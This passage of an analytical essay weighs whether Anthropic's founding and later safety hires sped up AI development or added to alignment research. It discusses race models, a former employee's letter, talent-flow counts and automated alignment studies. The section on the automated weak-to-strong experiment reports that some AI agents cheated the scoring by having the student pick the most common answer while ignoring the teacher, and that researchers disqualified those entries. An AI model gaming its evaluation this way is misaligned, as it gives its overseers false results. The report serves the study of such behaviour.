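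Some experimental evidence suggests that people react to rivals this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put volunteers in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between a Safe move, worth one step, and an Unsafe move, worth one and a half. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Across 338 participants, people were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those ahead. These findings come from an exploratory analysis done after the preregistered predictions failed. Because every player had an opponent, the experiment cannot show how people would behave without one. Still, Altman's reaction looks much like the participants'.

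### From research to the frontier

Anthropic's founders had wanted to do more research and less product work than OpenAI. They launched Claude a few months after ChatGPT and mostly followed OpenAI for some time. Three people told Reuters that around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because he had seen OpenAI succeed with them. In those years, it is easier to show that OpenAI sped up Anthropic than that Anthropic sped up OpenAI.

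That changed in late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for writing software. OpenAI, which earned much of its revenue from people paying for ChatGPT, focused more on business customers and put more resources into its own coding product, Codex. By April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer was trying to reassure staff demoralised by Anthropic's growth.

The companies then raced to go public. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, and OpenAI followed a week later. When OpenAI's finance chief clashed with Altman over whether the company could be ready in time, he reportedly told her to figure it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will follow soon, "and vice versa".

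Coding is probably a better example of acceleration than ChatGPT. An AI that programs well can help its makers build the next AI, while a popular chatbot helps only indirectly, by bringing in money. OpenAI already had a coding model, Codex, which Kahn described in January 2023, so the idea did not come from Anthropic. But Anthropic made coding more urgent for OpenAI, which had far more consumer users. No one knows how many months of progress this added.

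### Zarkesh's letter

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) tries to explain how a cautious company came to push so hard. Zarkesh describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, rising to lead a research infrastructure team, and quitting about three months before the letter appeared in November 2026. One reason for leaving was that Zarkesh was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

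Zarkesh starts from the belief, which brought many people to Anthropic, that the company is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead. That makes it easier to justify compromises on safety that protect the company's position, and harder to justify anything that might lose it the lead.

Zarkesh thinks this explains how the strategy changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to make models more capable at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it thought it desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In Zarkesh's view, this pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on the same goal. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's, a technique called distillation.

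The reasoning also depends on a low opinion of everyone else. If Altman turned out to be trustworthy, Anthropic would have a weaker case for racing him, so people at Anthropic have a reason to keep distrusting him. Zarkesh believes this has made the company too hawkish about its competitors and China, and has hindered agreements to slow down. When OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, which labs normally guard closely, Zarkesh called it an olive branch, but acknowledged that a limit based on those figures might suit OpenAI commercially.

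Zarkesh still gives Anthropic a good deal of credit. The letter calls the founding premise sincere and describes Amodei as driven by "immense care for the world". It praises the company's alignment research, its work on regulation and its efforts to make people aware of AI's dangers. It also lists recent sacrifices: Anthropic let in outside evaluators, delayed its next big training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

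Those sacrifices are hard to explain if the wish to stay ahead always wins. Zarkesh also doesn't estimate how much time the world has lost because of Anthropic, and someone with a motive to distrust Altman may still be right to. Sutskever, who was not defending Anthropic, also accused Altman of lying. The letter is more convincing about how Anthropic's staff reason, which Zarkesh saw for nearly two years.

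### What an extra competitor does

Hostility between labs is also a factor in an early mathematical model of the race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level, *c*, between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

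A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, their own included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one race out of *n*, and in those races it has just made a disaster more likely by ε. Gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives:

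*s* = μ / (*en*)

If μ is as large as *en* or larger, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise more teams mean less safety, because a team with many rivals seldom expects to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. More hostility also means less safety, because losing hurts more. With μ set at 1, the formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | Full hostility (*e* = 1) | Half hostility (*e* = 0.5) |
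|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

These results are not forecasts, but they show that a third team makes matters worse at either level of hostility, and that three half-hostile teams are safer than two fully hostile ones. Anthropic does badly on both the number of teams and hostility, because it added a team and its founders left out of distrust for the people they would then be competing against. The *e* in the model stands for how bad a rival's victory would seem, which for Amodei depended partly on who would control AGI. Personal dislike has not helped. At a summit in India in February 2026, Altman and Amodei stood side by side and refused to join hands when the prime minister encouraged everyone on stage to do so.

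Armstrong and colleagues thought the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage mergers. After OpenAI's directors fired Altman in 2023, they briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic in talks with Amodei, who would have led the combined lab. Many OpenAI employees were furious when they heard.

The result about extra teams also holds when every team knows everyone's skill, which is probably closer to the situation of labs that publish test scores. It can reverse when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

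The model has serious limits as a guide to Anthropic. It calculates the risk of disaster but does not include time, so it cannot be used to estimate how much sooner AI would arrive. It assumes that all teams have the same values, so it cannot represent a newcomer that is more careful than the rest, as Anthropic claims to be. It also assumes that each new team has its own skill, whereas Anthropic took much of its early skill from OpenAI.

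*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses that last point with a newer model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed total of resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. So OpenAI's loss of staff would not simply have cancelled out Anthropic's gain. The total also grew, because Anthropic attracted new money. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November share sale at more than $81 billion. In the same model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. A cautious public entrant can improve outcomes in some settings, but Anthropic is a private business with investors to satisfy.

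### The coalition statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The statement accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

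The statement's broad list of names includes the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. With that range of names, the statement is embarrassing for Anthropic but weak evidence that the company sped up AI, because Verdon is unlikely to object to speed. The preamble also describes Anthropic's rivals as racing. It criticizes Anthropic in particular for using a reputation for safety to advance commercial and political ambitions. That charge of hypocrisy could be true even if AI would have arrived just as soon without Anthropic.

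### Would others have raced anyway?

Anthropic's defenders say that powerful AI was coming whatever the company's founders did, so it was better to have a careful lab among the leaders. Much of the record supports them. When Amodei's group left, OpenAI already had GPT-3, a commercial product and Microsoft's backing. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 relied on. By the time Anthropic launched a chatbot, OpenAI had millions of users.

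Some critics reply that the founders had helped make the race inevitable while they were at OpenAI. In Hao's account, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, though some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build the larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. In January 2020 he and several future Anthropic colleagues published "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's performance improves as its size, data and compute increase. Competitors could use them as a guide to where to spend their money.

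Few competitors acted on this straight away. Hao reports that Google's leaders would not adopt a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT frightened them, and that Meta's leaders turned down similar requests. So in 2020 it was far from obvious that someone else would have done what Amodei's team did.

But that argument is about what the founders did before they left. If they had stayed, they would presumably have kept building larger models at OpenAI, which would have had one fewer competitor. Their record there gives good reason to doubt that they ever slowed the technology, but it is weak evidence that their leaving sped it up.

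OpenAI's founders had used much the same reasoning in 2015. Kahn describes a dinner at which Altman, Musk and others discussed setting up a rival lab, because Google had bought DeepMind and might monopolise AGI. Five years later, Amodei's group distrusted OpenAI and set up a rival lab of its own. Each group added a competitor to a race that was already under way.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) challenges the assumption behind this reasoning, that racing is the best choice whatever one's opponents do. Racing makes opponents more likely to race, so their speed is partly a response to one's own. That argument concerns racing to AGI in general, but the ChatGPT launch fits it well, because OpenAI had been discussing a slower option and dropped it when it heard about a rival.

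So the defence answers the claim that there would have been no race without Anthropic, but it does much less to show that the race would have been as fast. In 2022 the departures probably sped up one product by a few months at most. Their effect has probably grown since late 2025, because Anthropic now sets the pace in coding and OpenAI has moved people and money to keep up. Other labs can also now cite Anthropic as one of the competitors that keep them from slowing down.

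## Do the later hires add to safety research or only move it?

Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI when Leike and Schulman joined it in 2024, so what happened to their research matters more than whether they added to the race. Changing employers does not in itself change the number of alignment researchers. The move helps if the researcher gets more done in the new job or if the vacancy brings someone new into the field, but it does harm if it leads colleagues at the old lab to give up safety work.

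To see how these effects add up, suppose a researcher produces 1 unit of useful safety research a year at the old lab and 1.5 at the new one, and everyone else involved produces 1.

| What happens at the old lab | Change in the mover's output | Change in other people's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post stays empty | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A newcomer to the field fills the post | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
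| A researcher from a third lab fills it, and that lab hires nobody | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| The team closes and four colleagues stop safety work | +0.5 | −4 | −3.5 |

If a researcher's output rises 50% after a move, the loss of a single colleague from safety work more than cancels the gain. OpenAI reassigned about 25 people when it dissolved the Superalignment team, and it is unclear how many of them carried on with safety work. Leike's exit doesn't fully explain why some stopped, because Sutskever left the same week and the team was already short of chips. A team leader also affects far more research than his own. The example therefore can't be used to calculate Leike's net effect, but it does show that the
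calculation has to include how his exit affected research at OpenAI as well as his results at Anthropic.

### What Leike took to Anthropic

In his announcement of 28 May 2024, quoted in *The Breaking Point* (2025), Leike wrote that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the superalignment mission" and named three subjects for his new team.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. For example, models already write a great deal of code. If they write millions of lines that no programmer can follow, developers will need another way to tell whether the code does what they intended. One approach is to have a second model point out mistakes that a human reviewer would miss.

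Weak-to-strong generalisation is a way to study that problem before such systems exist. Researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and test whether it outperforms the weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI smarter than they are. Leike's team at OpenAI had trained GPT-4 this way on answers from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, and GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

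The third subject, automated alignment research, was the Superalignment team's old plan to have AI systems do alignment research. Leike had discussed it in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*.

So Leike took an existing research programme with him. His move added to safety research only if the programme has got further at Anthropic than it would have at OpenAI.

### Nine copies of Claude

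The programme's most striking result came in April 2026, from a study that combined all three subjects. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, with Leike as last author, asked whether AI agents could find better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

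gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the student's score when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 65%, and the best possible score is 80%, the gap recovered is 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent their own and submit unlimited attempts for scoring.

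The agents' methods also worked less well outside the setting where they were developed. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's plainer account of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, and that the second best made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer every time. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

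In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults in small models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For all ten, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On average the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours, though the people could not test and revise their proposals as the agents did. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

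Leike did not co-author the August paper, but it follows the plan he and Sutskever had set out at OpenAI. The two studies suggest that the plan can work for problems with a clear score. Many alignment problems have no such score, as Anthropic acknowledged when it published the first study.

### How much of this needed Anthropic?

Most of the April experiment could have happened elsewhere. The teacher and student were small models that anyone can download, and many university groups could afford the $18,000 it cost. Because the experiment cost so little, it doesn't show whether Anthropic gave Leike the computing power he says he lacked at OpenAI.

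A few parts did need a frontier lab. Only Anthropic could have tried the method in its own training system, where the gain disappeared. In the August study, agents also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, and it came close to the released model's alignment scores on the ten faults. A researcher outside the labs could not have run that test, but one at OpenAI could have run something like it on OpenAI's models.

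The April team published its code and data, so OpenAI can use the work even though it no longer employs Leike. But safety staff do more than publish research. *Alignment*, a page about Anthropic's alignment team, also describes training Claude to be honest and harmless and testing how it behaves in unusual situations. That work mainly improves Claude. When a researcher who does it leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, the move makes Anthropic's models safer partly by taking that work away from OpenAI's.

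Anthropic has also used these projects to bring people in. Both studies drew on its fellowship programme, which funds outside researchers and pairs them with mentors. A well-known hire could add much more than their own research by attracting people who would otherwise have done something else. The benefit is smaller if those people would have studied alignment at a university anyway.

If AI agents can do a good deal of alignment work for a few dollars an hour, a senior researcher's own output will matter less than how much computing power he can persuade his employer to spend on that work. Moving from a lab that refuses his requests to one that actually grants them would then be more valuable than I estimated with my invented 50%.

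Leike still appears to work at Anthropic. He signed the April paper, and MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, describes him in an undated profile, *Jan Leike*, as co-leading the Alignment Science team. In September 2026 Stanciuc called Hubinger the alignment science lead, so the two may share the job, or Hubinger may have taken over.

### Schulman moves on

Schulman had less time to produce anything at Anthropic. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, reported that Schulman left after about five months. He joined the company that Murati was setting up after resigning from OpenAI in September 2024, which became Thinking Machines Lab. Goldman could not establish why he left so soon for a company that had not yet announced what it would make.

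He seems to have stayed there. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel introduced him as one of three researchers at "openish companies". That description fits Thinking Machines, whose first product helps people adapt openly available models, much better than OpenAI or Anthropic.

In January 2026 OpenAI rehired his colleagues Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of Thinking Machines' co-founders, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of its founding team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cited reports that a fourth researcher, Lia Guy, was also going to OpenAI. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion six months earlier.

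Safety is not among the likely reasons for the returns to OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration with the startup's unclear product plans, though the plans had recently improved. Young labs also struggle to get as many chips as established ones. At OpenAI, Zoph was to report to the head of applications, with Metz and Schoenholz under him, which suggests that OpenAI wanted the three for products. These returns fit the idea of a revolving door better than Leike's move does.

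### Counting the moves

The best-known figure for movement between OpenAI and Anthropic is an estimate by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that studied hiring in the technology industry using its own database of more than 650 million professionals. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way (Fortune, 2025). Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

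So some engineers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, but far fewer than moved the other way. The ratio doesn't show how many people moved, since eight moves against one would give the same result as 400 against 50. The estimate also dates from the first half of 2025, before the hiring battles of the following year.

Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows* (2026) is more recent but less reliable, because a machine compiled it from public reports and nobody reviewed it. It lists 41 moves by researchers between January 2025 and August 2026. Meta received 24, Anthropic seven and OpenAI six. OpenAI's six all arrived in 2026, and if they include the four people from Thinking Machines, at most two can have come from Anthropic. But the press mostly reports on famous researchers, so a list like this will miss nearly everyone else.

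Neither count separates safety researchers from other staff. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic but worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable. John Jumper, the most prominent recent arrival on Keenable's list, came from Google DeepMind and won a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures. Murati's startup hired Christian Gibson from OpenAI's supercomputing team. Moves like these may speed up the new employer's work without improving safety. An 8-to-1 ratio among engineers is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was winning the competition for talent, but very weak evidence about where alignment research was going.

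### Carlsmith's case for joining

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent years studying the risks of AI at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained in unusual detail why he was leaving to help design Claude's character. He put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

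He joined anyway, because he thought frontier labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can. They can study alignment on the most advanced models and publish the results, show the public evidence of dangerous behaviour, set an example for the industry and support regulation with some authority. He also thought his background suited the job, and wanted to see how the problems he had written about looked from inside a lab. He expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, but he did not think his choice depended on that, because he thought a person can do good work inside an organisation that is harmful overall.

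Carlsmith listed many objections to working at Anthropic. The company might speed up the AI race, and people who want to restrain AI companies may do better from outside them. An employee may also speak less freely, absorb colleagues' opinions or go easy on a company whose shares he owns. Carlsmith's presence might lead others to trust Anthropic too much. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. He told a reader that he planned to accept shares for the time being, despite the conflict of interest.

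Many of these considerations matter little when someone moves between two labs. At OpenAI, Leike already had access to advanced models, shares in the company and limits on what he could say. He gained from moving only to the extent that Anthropic gave him more resources or listened to him more. An alignment researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic also doesn't give up a career as an outside critic, the way Carlsmith partly did.

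One of Carlsmith's objections applies more strongly to the hires from OpenAI, though. He worried that Anthropic was already taking too much of the safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company and leave the field too dependent on one organisation. Carlsmith, who came from a grant-maker, accepted that his own move added to the problem. Leike's and Schulman's moves also took safety researchers away from another frontier lab, OpenAI, which went on building frontier models without them.

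Carlsmith felt worse about the future when he imagined the industry without Anthropic, but he warned that such a comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. Leike, for example, could have stayed at OpenAI and kept asking for chips. Given how often managers had refused him, he probably got more research done by leaving. It is much harder to say whether that gain made up for what OpenAI lost.
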